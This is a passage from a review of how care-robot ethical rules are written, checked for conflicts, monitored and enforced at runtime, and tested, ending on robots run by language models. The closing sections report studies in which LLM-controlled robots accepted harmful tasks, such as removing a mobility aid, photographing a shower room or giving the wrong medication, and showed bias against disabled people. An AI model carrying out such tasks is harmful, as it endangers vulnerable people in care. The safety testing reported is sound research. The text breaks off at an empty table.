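"Unless" can also mislead the people who write the rules. In everyday English, "open the curtains unless she is undressed" means that the robot should leave them closed if she is. In the SLEEC language, a defeater with no response only cancels the duty to open them, so a robot that opened them anyway would not break the rule. To protect her, the writers have to add "in which case do not open them", with a time limit so that the ban ends. Assadi and Inverardi would replace "unless" with explicit ifs and elses. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) keeps the rules as people write them but gives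 them a precise logical reading that standard solvers on robots can use.

Sensible rules can also fail in combination. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives another rule for the dressing robot: when the user asks for help with dressing, the robot must start within ten minutes unless the curtains are open. Suppose a claustrophobic user is undressed and highly distressed. The robot opens the curtains for her, which removes its duty to dress her. It could then leave her undressed indefinitely, with the curtains open, without breaking either rule.

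### A smoke alarm during a refusal

Calinescu and colleagues fit the writing and checking of rules into a process with five stages:

1. List what the robot can sense and do.
2. Write the rules, for example by the method that Townsend and colleagues describe.
3. Check the rules for conflicts, gaps and other faults.
4. Build the rules into the robot's design, its training data and the controls that operate while it runs.
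5. Verify that the design obeys the rules.

If the team finds a fault at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier stage. If they cannot fix the fault, they should cancel the project.

The worked example is ALMI, the home-assistance robot. Its designers chose two tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. ALMI helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules are:

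- **R1.** When it is time for a meal, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- **R2.** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3.** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

R2 and R3 conflict if the smoke alarm sounds soon after someone on the floor has refused help. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in the rule itself but as three when they discuss the clash. With the four minutes in the rule, the arithmetic is as follows. Let the robot detect the person at minute 0, and let the alarm sound at minute t. The ban runs from 0 to 4, and the call is due between t and t + 2. The whole of that window lies inside the ban when

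t ≥ 0 and t + 2 ≤ 4, that is, 0 ≤ t ≤ 2.

If the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall, the robot has to break one of the rules. With a three-minute ban, it would have to do so only if the alarm sounded in the first minute.

| Alarm sounds | Call due | Can the robot obey both rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute before the fall | By minute 1 | Only if it called before the fall |
| 1 minute after the fall | Between minutes 1 and 3 | No |
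| 2 minutes after the fall | Between minutes 2 and 4 | No |
| 3 minutes after the fall | Between minutes 3 and 5 | Yes, by waiting until the ban ends |

Even when the robot can obey both rules, the result may be poor. In the last row, it must wait a minute beside a person on the floor while the smoke spreads.

Getir Yaman and colleagues find such conflicts using tock-CSP, a process algebra (a notation that describes systems as patterns of events). In tock-CSP, an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A program translates the rules into tock-CSP, and a model checker called FDR compares them two at a time. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro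 and Burholt, 2024) presents software for writing and checking rules this way.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot's two-minute window for calling will then always outlast the ban. The rules still clash if the alarm sounded a minute and a half before the fall and the robot has not yet called, because the 30 seconds it has left are all inside the ban. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this clash.

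The shorter ban also applies when there is no fire, so someone who falls, understands the risk and refuses help is now protected from an unwanted call for one minute instead of four. A designer could also remove the conflict without shortening the ban, by splitting "call emergency support" into two events, a fire call and a medical call. Refusing an ambulance would then have no effect on calling the fire brigade.

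### The person who cannot answer

R3's other fault is that it fails a person who has fainted and so cannot assent. Its ban ends after four minutes, but no rule requires a call after that, so the person's rescue would depend on the rest of the robot's software. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by adding a new measure, whether the user is responsive, and therefore a new capability. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to check for a response. The revised rule, R3′, combines this with the shorter ban:

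| Person on the floor | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

Implementing the rule on the robot can easily undo the repair. Calinescu and colleagues' description of how to build R3′ into ALMI mentions a guardrail that prevents a call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies, such as the one about smoke. A programmer who followed that description literally would bring back the original fault, because it omits the user's responsiveness.

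R3′ also leaves open how often the robot should check, which can decide whether a person gets help. A woman on the floor might say no and lose consciousness two minutes later. If the robot reports a person on the floor only once, it has already applied the rule to her refusal, and nothing requires it to call. If it reports her again every minute, it will find her unresponsive at the next report and call. But as long as she is awake and refusing, each new report also starts a new one-minute ban, and these back-to-back bans would block the smoke call again. Calinescu and colleagues list timing among the unsolved problems, because a robot's sensors update many times a second while a person's consent may stand for days.

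### A design that responds too late

To check that a robot will follow its rules quickly enough, engineers model its control software in RoboChart, a diagram language based on states and the transitions between them. A tool converts the diagram into tock-CSP, and FDR compares the result with the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP partly because it can be used both to compare rules with one another and to check a design against them. They also had to adapt the usual comparison to allow for measures such as temperature. A rule that applies above a certain temperature should not require the robot to carry a thermometer if it can get the temperature from the heating system.

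Calinescu and colleagues imagine a version of ALMI whose engineers have mistakenly let it finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker returns a counterexample to R3, with one tock for each minute:

| Minutes after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when it detects the user on the floor |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The user assents and the robot calls emergency support |

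The call comes a minute late. Getting the user's assent takes two minutes in this sequence, so the robot would have to drop the ingredients within two minutes to meet the limit. Care-O-bot had a similar problem with one errand delaying another, but here the rule writers had set a deadline, so the checker could show that the delay broke it.

Once a design passes, existing tools can translate the diagram into code, which reduces the risk that a programmer adds a mistake. In the proof, however, timing starts only when the robot detects the person. If she falls in the bedroom at 9:00 and the robot finds her at 10:00, it obeys R3 by calling at 10:04. A rule about how quickly the robot must find her would need a different trigger, and the robot would have to patrol or watch every room, which would reduce her privacy.

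### Checking the whole set

Comparing rules in pairs can miss faults that involve three or more rules. Feng and colleagues show this with three rules about opening curtains. The first requires the robot to open them within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. The second requires it to send a signal when it gets such a request, with the same exception. The third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone.

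Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, therefore checks all the rules at once. It translates them into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a history (a timed sequence of events and measures) that satisfies them all. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of fault that the tool checks for. In the table, L is the set of histories that satisfy every rule.

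| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | No history in L triggers the rule |
| Conflict in some situations | The rules are unbroken so far, but once a certain rule applies, every continuation breaks one |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule leaves L unchanged |
| Over-restrictiveness | No history in L achieves a stated purpose |
| Insufficiency | Some history in L includes a stated harm |

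As an example of over-restrictiveness, suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its designers want it to be able to stay for at least 30 minutes, the two rules together prevent this, although neither does so alone.

R1 is an example of insufficiency. If the user is busy at lunchtime, the robot must remind her later, but none of the three rules requires it ever to tell her about lunch. A robot that put off the reminder until she went to bed would obey R1, and a user with a poor memory might not eat.

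The tool translates the solver's answer into language a lawyer or nurse can read. When no suitable history exists, it uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible. When the rules allow a harm, it shows a short sequence of events in which the harm occurs.

The checks for over-restrictiveness and insufficiency cover only the purposes and harms that somebody has written down, and the result can depend on the wording. Suppose ALMI's stated purpose is to be able to call for help when a person is on the floor. The original R3 passes because there is at least one history in which the person assents and the robot calls. The fault appears only if the purpose mentions a person who does not respond. Feng and colleagues prove that the conflicts reported by the conflict check are real, but the check does not search for every conflict, so rules that pass may still conflict.

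### What the checkers found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including ALMI and a dressing robot. The others ranged from a hospital triage system to a drone that looks for tree disease. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They reviewed the rules by hand before the tool checked them, so their review had missed the faults described below.

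| System | Rules | Defeaters | Conflicts | Redundant rules | Over-restrictive | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All nine systems | 233 | 111 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |

These results add up to 68 faults, although Feng and colleagues report 62 in their summary. Kolyakov and colleagues later report 40 for a study that also produced 233 rules. The tool took less than a minute per system on an ordinary laptop. It also raised six concerns that the rule writers dismissed as spurious, four of them about the two care robots.

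Readers miss conflicts because there are many combinations of rules to check (ALMI's 39 rules form 741 pairs and 9,139 groups of three) and because each conflict that the tool found arose only in narrow circumstances. The gaps are more revealing than the conflicts, and all nine systems had at least one. The tool can show that the rules allow something, but people have to decide whether they object, and those who looked at the gaps did not always agree at first on whether they mattered. In one case, they had to decide whether letting patients disconnect their own health sensors was a harm at all.

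The tool found no over-restrictive rules for ALMI in 2024. If the rules it checked included R3, nobody had listed helping an unresponsive person as a separate purpose. That would be a striking omission for a robot meant to respond to falls, and it would show that passing the check can mean little when the list of purposes is short.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The rule writers were co-authors of the paper, though they worked separately from the people who built the tool. The study had no control group. The eight participants included no residents or professional carers, and learning what those people value requires interviews and field studies. The rule writers said that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review, but they also wanted it to suggest repairs.

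Kolyakov and colleagues later shortened the explanations and tested them with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. For one ALMI conflict, the new version listed only the three measures that mattered, where the old one had listed 15. All four solved problems faster with the new version. The comparison is rough because each person used the two versions on different problems, and the new version also autocompleted words.

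### Language models as drafters and debuggers

Language models are an obvious way to meet the demand for suggested repairs. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to turn norms into checkable rules. Calinescu and colleagues also mention a 2025 tool by Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu that uses a language model to help people understand and debug the faults that the process-algebra checker finds.

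Combining a language model with a checker is better than trusting the model's rules outright, because the checker can catch a rule that contradicts another. But a model asked to resolve the clash between the smoke alarm and the refusal could easily propose the one-minute ban. The checks on R2 and R3 would then pass, and everyone who refused help would lose three minutes of protection. Someone still has to read the proposed repair and work out who would be worse off under it.

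Language models might be more useful for supplying common sense. A solver treats "assents" and "is responsive" as unrelated facts, so it will check cases in which an unconscious person says yes. People rarely think to write down that this is impossible. A language model could suggest hundreds of links between facts for a person to accept or reject. Accepting a wrong link would be dangerous, because the solver would then ignore situations that can happen. For example, a reviewer might accept "a person who is speaking is responsive", even though people can talk in their sleep or in delirium.

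### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is undressed and whether she is highly distressed, and neither is a simple yes or no. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic to turn them into numbers. For clothing, the user gives each type of garment a score and sets a threshold, such as 0.8. A top might score 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so a user wearing both scores 0.9 and counts as dressed. A sock and a hat together score 0.23, so a user wearing nothing else counts as undressed. Users can choose scores and a threshold that fit their own standards of modesty.

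For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It rates how well each reading fits categories such as "low" or "high", and a table of rules assigns a level of distress to each combination. There are three categories for each of the four inputs, so 81 combinations need a level. The final score is a weighted average,

D = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where dᵢ is 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, and wᵢ is how well the readings fit rule i. Each weight is the fit of the worst-fitting reading. Above 0.6, the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains even if she is undressed.

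In their illustration, the distress score D is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. Suppose that only the rules for medium and high distress apply, and that the rules for high distress have a share h of the total weight. Then D = 0.5 + 0.3h, which passes 0.6 when h is more than a third. A score of 0.635 corresponds to h = 0.45, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed even though the evidence for medium distress is slightly stronger. This might be the right choice, since ignoring real distress could be worse than a moment's exposure. But it is an ethical choice, and a resident who reads "unless the user is highly distressed" would not know that anyone had made it.

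The measurements are a bigger worry. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi count a heart rate as fully "high" only above 180 beats a minute, which is about the maximum for that age by the usual rule of thumb. Someone could be terrified at 130 and still count as medium, while a fever can raise both temperature and heart rate in a person who is calm. Assadi and Inverardi worked through one example and did not test the method on users. Fuzzy logic forces designers to define vague words with numbers that readers can challenge, but it does not make those numbers right. Asking the user how she feels may often work better.

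### Can the rules ever be complete?

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's view that it is impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) similarly notes that what seems obviously reasonable to people in a situation is very hard to turn into requirements. Townsend and colleagues concede that the task of spelling out a principle can never be finished, and that a complete version would be too long to use.

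The case studies support the objection. To repair the faults they found, the rule writers added 52 rules and deleted only nine. Each new rule can interact with all the existing ones, so Townsend and colleagues send every revised rule back for another round of questions. They stop when nobody raises a further concern, but that can happen because people are tired or because the person who would have objected is absent.

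A finite set of rules can trivially cover every situation if the designer adds the rule "in any other situation, stop and ask a person". But the robot may not recognise when that rule should apply. For example, R3 covered the unconscious person but gave the wrong answer.

SLEEC rules may not need to describe everything a robot should do. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses them to correct a robot's behaviour while it is operating. According to the paper, the rules govern how the robot responds to particular conditions, and other software handles its overall goals. This reduces what the rules must cover, and an incomplete set of limits is usually better than none.

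Calinescu and colleagues reply, more strictly, that a project should not go ahead unless it can pass every stage. A project might fail because the people involved cannot agree on the rules, because the robot needs a capability that nobody can build or afford, such as reliably telling an unconscious person from a silent one, or because removing an intrusive camera would leave the robot too limited to be worth having. The researchers regard cancelling such a project as a success, because it keeps a harmful robot out of people's homes and may alert regulators to a gap in the law.

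This staged process handles known problems well, and a developer who takes it seriously will have to give up some profitable products. It does not address Turing's objection about circumstances nobody thought of, because a rule set with an undiscovered gap passes every stage. The threat of cancellation may even discourage a company from looking for more gaps once its robot has passed, unless someone outside the company looks for them.

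Calinescu and colleagues call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules, but do not yet have any. One option is a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations and software engineers use to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs. Two teams separately search the same rule set for gaps. If one finds 12 gaps, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different gaps between them, so about four probably remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, as two teams of engineers might, so it would be better to make up the second team of residents and night staff.

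## Enforcement and testing on running robots

The first proof that Care-O-bot goes where its user sends it assumed that nobody would ring the doorbell. Every design-time proof depends on such assumptions, and they will sometimes fail in real homes. Assumptions about people are especially likely to fail. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* that people grow less cautious around a machine as they get used to it. They cut corners and steer closer to obstacles, so a proof that assumes a careful new user may no longer apply six months later.

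Developers therefore also check robots while they run. A runtime monitor is a program that compares what the robot is doing with a requirement, often written in temporal logic. It covers much less than a model checker because it checks one execution instead of all of them. But it monitors the real robot, so developers don't have to predict every event in advance, such as a doorbell ringing.

### Reporting a breach and preventing one

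Runtime enforcement changes what the robot does, whereas a monitor that only keeps a log may report a breach after the harm has happened. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) shows the difference with a simulated robot that has wheels and an arm. Separate programs control the wheels and the arm, and neither has information about what the other is doing. The robot picks up a box and sets off on a five-metre trip. After two metres, it receives a request to open its gripper. The robot drops the box unless enforcement is on, in which case the monitor rejects the request and the robot carries the box to its destination.

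To intervene, the monitor has to send messages as well as block them. If the arm has already accepted a command, blocking its progress reports to other programs won't stop it, so the monitor has to send a cancellation. If the monitor blocks a command before it reaches the arm, it has to send a proper refusal to the program that issued the command, or that program will wait indefinitely for an answer.

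Enforcement also cannot prevent unsafe behaviour that the rules allow. In this example, the robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position, and it may not begin a new arm movement while driving. Suppose one program commands the arm to reach out and another commands the wheels to drive a moment later. The arm may still count as folded, so the first rule allows the robot to drive, and the second rule does not stop the arm because it was already moving. The robot could then drive off with its arm extending, without breaking either rule.

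Monitoring also takes time. In a test with 400 very short computing tasks, it raised the total time from 0.9 to 8.8 seconds, adding about 20 milliseconds per task. That delay would not matter when a robot is fetching a drink, but it could when the robot has to react to a sudden movement.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), designers should specify which assumption or constraint each monitor checks, which signal it uses and how often, what counts as a breach, how quickly the robot must respond, and who must handle the event. The last item is easy to forget in a private home, where there may be nobody to respond to an alert at night. Monitors can also fail, for example by using stale data or sending more alerts than people can handle.

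### A rehabilitation robot with nine rules

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues apply enforcement to SLEEC rules in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, supervises a humanoid robot in an imagined rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot guides patients through exercises, reminds them about meals and calls a nurse when necessary. It counts repetitions with its camera, and patients wear smartwatches that send it their heart rate, activity and glucose trends. Nine rules cover training, meals and requests for patients' data.

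The exercise rule applies when a patient is not exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, encourage them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they want to proceed.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

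The researchers chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who merely lacked motivation. In their logic, an exception takes effect only if every earlier exception also applies. If C₀ is the situation that triggers the rule and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the exceptions, the robot gives response i when

C₀ and C₁ and … and Cᵢ are true, and Cᵢ₊₁ is false.

For the last exception, there is no Cᵢ₊₁ to check. The table applies this formula to patients whose exercises have caused a physical problem:

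| Did the patient finish the repetitions? | Has the robot already encouraged them? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| No | No | Encourage the patient |
| No | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

A patient who finishes a set with a painful knee therefore gets another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues say that the robot's other software should handle severe physical problems, so the patient's safety depends on software outside the rules.

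The mealtime rule has the same structure, with more worrying results. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds them. If they are asleep, it gently wakes them, unless they are in REM sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. Under the final exception, the robot must alert a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). As the formula is written, this exception applies only to patients in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat. A separate rule to alert a nurse whenever the risk arises would close this gap.

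SLEEC@run.time applies the rules in a continuous loop with four stages:

1. **Monitor.** Turn sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. **Analyse.** Work out which rules those conditions trigger.
3. **Plan.** Select the required response, such as alerting a nurse.
4. **Execute.** Translate the response into tasks for the robot's own software, which gives them priority over the tasks it had already planned.

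The rules are separate from the rest of the robot's software, so staff can replace them while the robot is running. This makes it easier to adapt the robot to a particular patient, but it also makes tampering easier, which was Vanderelst and Winfield's worry about explicit rules.

### What the 750 tests checked

To validate the rules, the researchers interviewed four academics who had published work on SLEEC rules. The academics generally thought the rules were correct but suggested several changes. One suggestion led to a new rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising, unless the patient has said that they prefer to exercise in silence. The researchers did not interview any nurses or patients. A diabetes nurse might have objected to the new rule, because tiredness can be a symptom of low blood sugar.

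They then generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and used the logic of the rules to work out the correct response to each. A small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, fed these conditions to the enforcement software, which ran mostly on a separate computer. The software chose the expected response in all 750 cases.

The tests are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly. But the expected responses came from the same logic as the rules, so a simple reminder would pass even for the patient at risk of hypoglycaemia. Finding that fault requires someone who knows what the patient needs.

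On average, a response reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the rule engine accounted for less than two milliseconds of that. The longest delay was 104 milliseconds. These delays are short enough for exercises and meals, but they do not include the time the robot needs to finish or safely abandon its current task.

The researchers also created 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default response and each exception as a clause. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it took only 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the biggest published one they considered, which has 39 rules. For realistic rule sets, writing good rules is likely to be a much bigger problem than running them quickly.

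In a separate demonstration, the researchers ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. It displayed an exercise and, when the second exception applied, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. The prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the minute's rest between exercises or the rule that the robot must alert a nurse if it fails to wake a sleeping patient within five minutes.

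### Can the robot tell that someone is distressed?

In the 750 tests, the enforcement software received every fact ready-made. In a real centre, the robot would have to work out the facts for itself, some of which are much harder to establish than others. A thermometer can show that a room is too warm, but no sensor directly measures distress. One of the meal rules depends on it, letting the robot offer a different approved food if a patient who wants something outside their diet is "particularly distressed". Complaints are an unreliable sign of distress, because a patient may be miserable in silence or complain at every meal while content.

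Even if a distress detector is fairly accurate, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose that patients are distressed at 20 meals out of 1,000, and that the detector recognises 90% of these cases but gives a false alarm at 10% of the other meals. It would detect distress 18 times and give 98 false alarms, so about 16% of its alarms would be right.

For the meal rule, this might be acceptable, because a false alarm only gets someone a different approved meal. If the same false alarms called a nurse, the staff would soon learn to ignore them. A single accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging whether a distress detector is good enough. Designers need to consider what the robot will do with each result, and test the detector on the people who will use the robot.

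Putting a number in a formal requirement can make this problem harder to notice. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. One required the robot to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". The researchers used an expert's experience of laboratory experiments to set the threshold at a probability of 0.9, so a robot that failed to detect one potential collision in ten would meet the requirement.

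They also require, more cautiously, that the robot stop moving immediately if it loses track of the user. The robot must detect that it has lost track, but it does not have to guess where the user's arm has gone. This detection can also fail, because a tracking system may lock on to the wrong thing and report no problem.

A robot can also adjust its behaviour as its estimate of a risk changes. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* describes a method that works out formulas for the risks before dressing begins. During dressing, the robot uses its sensors and the user's feedback to update the probabilities in those formulas. It can then recalculate the risks quickly because it does not have to run a model checker again. As a simplified example, suppose that a sleeve snags with probability p on each of two attempts. The risk of failing both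 times is p². If the robot raises its estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3, the risk rises from 1% to 9%, and the robot might stop to ask for help. So far, the method covers only snagged clothing.

### A verified supervisor for an unverified robot

Most robots rely on software that is too complicated to verify completely. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a small, verified supervisor to such a robot. Their four-wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store, using a laser scanner to estimate its position and plan its route. Those estimates are sometimes wrong, so its planned route can bring the robot too close to an obstacle.

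The supervisor is a BDI agent with one plan: if it believes an obstacle is within five centimetres, it orders the robot to stop. Another program, between the navigation software and the wheels, normally passes on the software's commands but sets the speed to zero when the supervisor orders a stop.

The researchers used AJPF, the model checker from the ETHAN studies, to verify the supervisor. The property was

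always (B too close → eventually B stopped),

with B again marking what the agent believes. They also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to verify a model of the program that controls access to the wheels. They proved that it replaces every command with zero speed after a stop request, and otherwise leaves commands unchanged.

The robot could still hit something despite these proofs. It was originally required to stop "immediately", but AJPF cannot handle deadlines, so the researchers proved only that it stops "eventually". At half a metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second would carry the robot five centimetres further. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it has sent the order to stop, without checking the wheels, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed.

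The agent's proof may have a further problem. In the code printed in the paper, the simulated surroundings sometimes give the agent the belief "stopped" but never the belief "too close". If the full code does the same, the property holds trivially, because the danger never arises.

In a simulated waste store, the supervisor had to intervene so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software. In physical tests in the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the safety limit. They do not report how many trials they ran. The supervisor and the navigation software shared a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. The researchers want the final version to use separate equipment for each.

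Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping does not always make a robot safe, since it might stop beside a hazard. This matters even more in care, where a robot that freezes while lifting someone out of bed leaves them suspended. A supervisor for such a robot would need a verified way to put the person down, which is much harder to design than an emergency stop.

### Three methods that check one another

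Simulations are more realistic than formal models but cover only a sample of situations. Experiments with people are the most realistic but also the slowest and most expensive. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies all three methods to the same task. When the results disagreed, the researchers looked for the cause and corrected whichever model was wrong. They call this approach corroborative verification and validation.

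BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, had to hand a table leg to a person. It was meant to let go only if its sensors showed that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling gently. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed.

The first formal model predicted a success rate of almost 100%. But only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded, because the robot sometimes dropped the table leg before the person could take it, which the formal model had not included as a possibility. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. Its grip failed three times, which was more often than the formal model had assumed but less often than in the simulation.

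Next, ten volunteers each tried the handover ten times, and 88 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The robot's grip failed in two attempts, the robot did not detect that the person was pulling in seven, and it did not detect the person's hand in three. The researchers adjusted the simulation to reflect these results, and 439 of 500 new simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

The formal model was harder to correct. Even with the measured sensor errors, it still predicted almost 100% success, because it let the robot keep reading its sensors until all three gave the right answer. If each sensor is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right together in about 86% of readings. Five failures in a row would then happen only about six times in 100,000. In the experiments, however, the missed pulls came from people who pulled too gently, and someone who pulls gently will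 probably keep doing so. The measured error rates were also for whole handovers, not single readings. The researchers therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, and then added the other faults:

| Change to the formal model | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| Use the measured sensor errors | Almost 100% |
| Allow one reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| Add a 2% chance that the grip fails | 88.2% |
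| Add a 0.2% chance that the software crashes | 88.0% |

The final figure is simply the chance that nothing goes wrong:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Webster and colleagues had used the experimental results to adjust both models. With only 100 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%, even if the attempts were independent. That whole range is below the 95% target, so the experiments still show that the robot missed it. Webster and colleagues accept that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate.

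The disagreements were more useful than the final agreement because they revealed the missing grip failures and the mistaken assumption about repeated readings. The simulations also exposed a software crash that occurred once in 500 runs and never in the experiments. In both, the robot sometimes broke its speed limit at the start.

Comparing the methods also exposed a badly written test. The robot was required to hand over the object if the person was ready, and it did so in all 446 relevant simulations but only 88 of 98 relevant experiments. The simulation's test treated the person as ready whenever the sensors indicated it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure. The 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time have the same limitation.

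A care robot's designers would probably care most about the opposite requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. If the robot is handing over a cup of hot tea, letting go too early could cause a serious burn. The formal model gave a 100% probability that the robot would comply, but it assumed that the person always behaved correctly and that the sensors never wrongly reported the person as ready. The experiments could not test either assumption because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulations included 53 relevant cases, and the robot passed them all, but they also relied on the sensors to define readiness.

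The volunteers were also unlike most people who need care. Eight of the ten had experience in robotics, none had a relevant disability, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. The most common failure came from pulling too gently, so people with weak hands would probably have had more trouble. A care version of the experiment should include such people and sometimes have them reach for the cup when they aren't ready to take its weight. The cup should hold cold water instead of tea.

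Researchers have since combined proofs and physical tests on other robots, including the one in the Safe-ROS study. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a space-debris-grasping robot whose requirements seemed to hold in simulation until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps. The same report still lists extending the corroborative approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. A handover lasts less than two minutes and has a clear result, whereas a care robot may spend all day with someone whose needs and abilities change.

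## Care robots controlled by learned models

A robot that spends all day with one person will get requests that nobody listed in advance, and hand-written rules handle these badly. Developers have therefore turned to learned models, mainly of two kinds. A vision-language model takes in text and images and produces text, which can include commands for the robot's other software. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind models that work together, one to talk to people and plan, and the other to move the robot.

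The earlier proofs do not apply to either kind. AJPF could check ETHAN because the agent used rules written by people to choose from a few plans. A language model makes up a new plan for each request, and it stores what it has learned as billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A model checker also cannot try every input, because the number of possible 384-by-384-pixel colour images has more than a million digits.

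The same request can also produce different actions. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a real robot's joints, to put a screwdriver into a toaster. The model refused in half of the trials, on the grounds that it could not tell whether the toaster was unplugged and cool. Such a robot can pass one test and fail the next, so researchers have to measure how often it fails.

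### Harmful instructions

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave the December 2023 versions of four chatbots a list of robot tasks and asked which were acceptable. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, although the request did not indicate that the person had agreed. The answers also depended on how a task was worded. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

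In a separate test, GPT-3.5 rated blind and paralysed people as less trustworthy collaborators, and the small model Mistral 7B chose a sad face for a robot meeting an old person. Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task. That standard suits their safety test, which asked each chatbot each question only once in a given form and so can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

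*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model planned actions for a simulated robot with 11 skills, in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The researchers gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding alarm or to give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

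| Model family | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|
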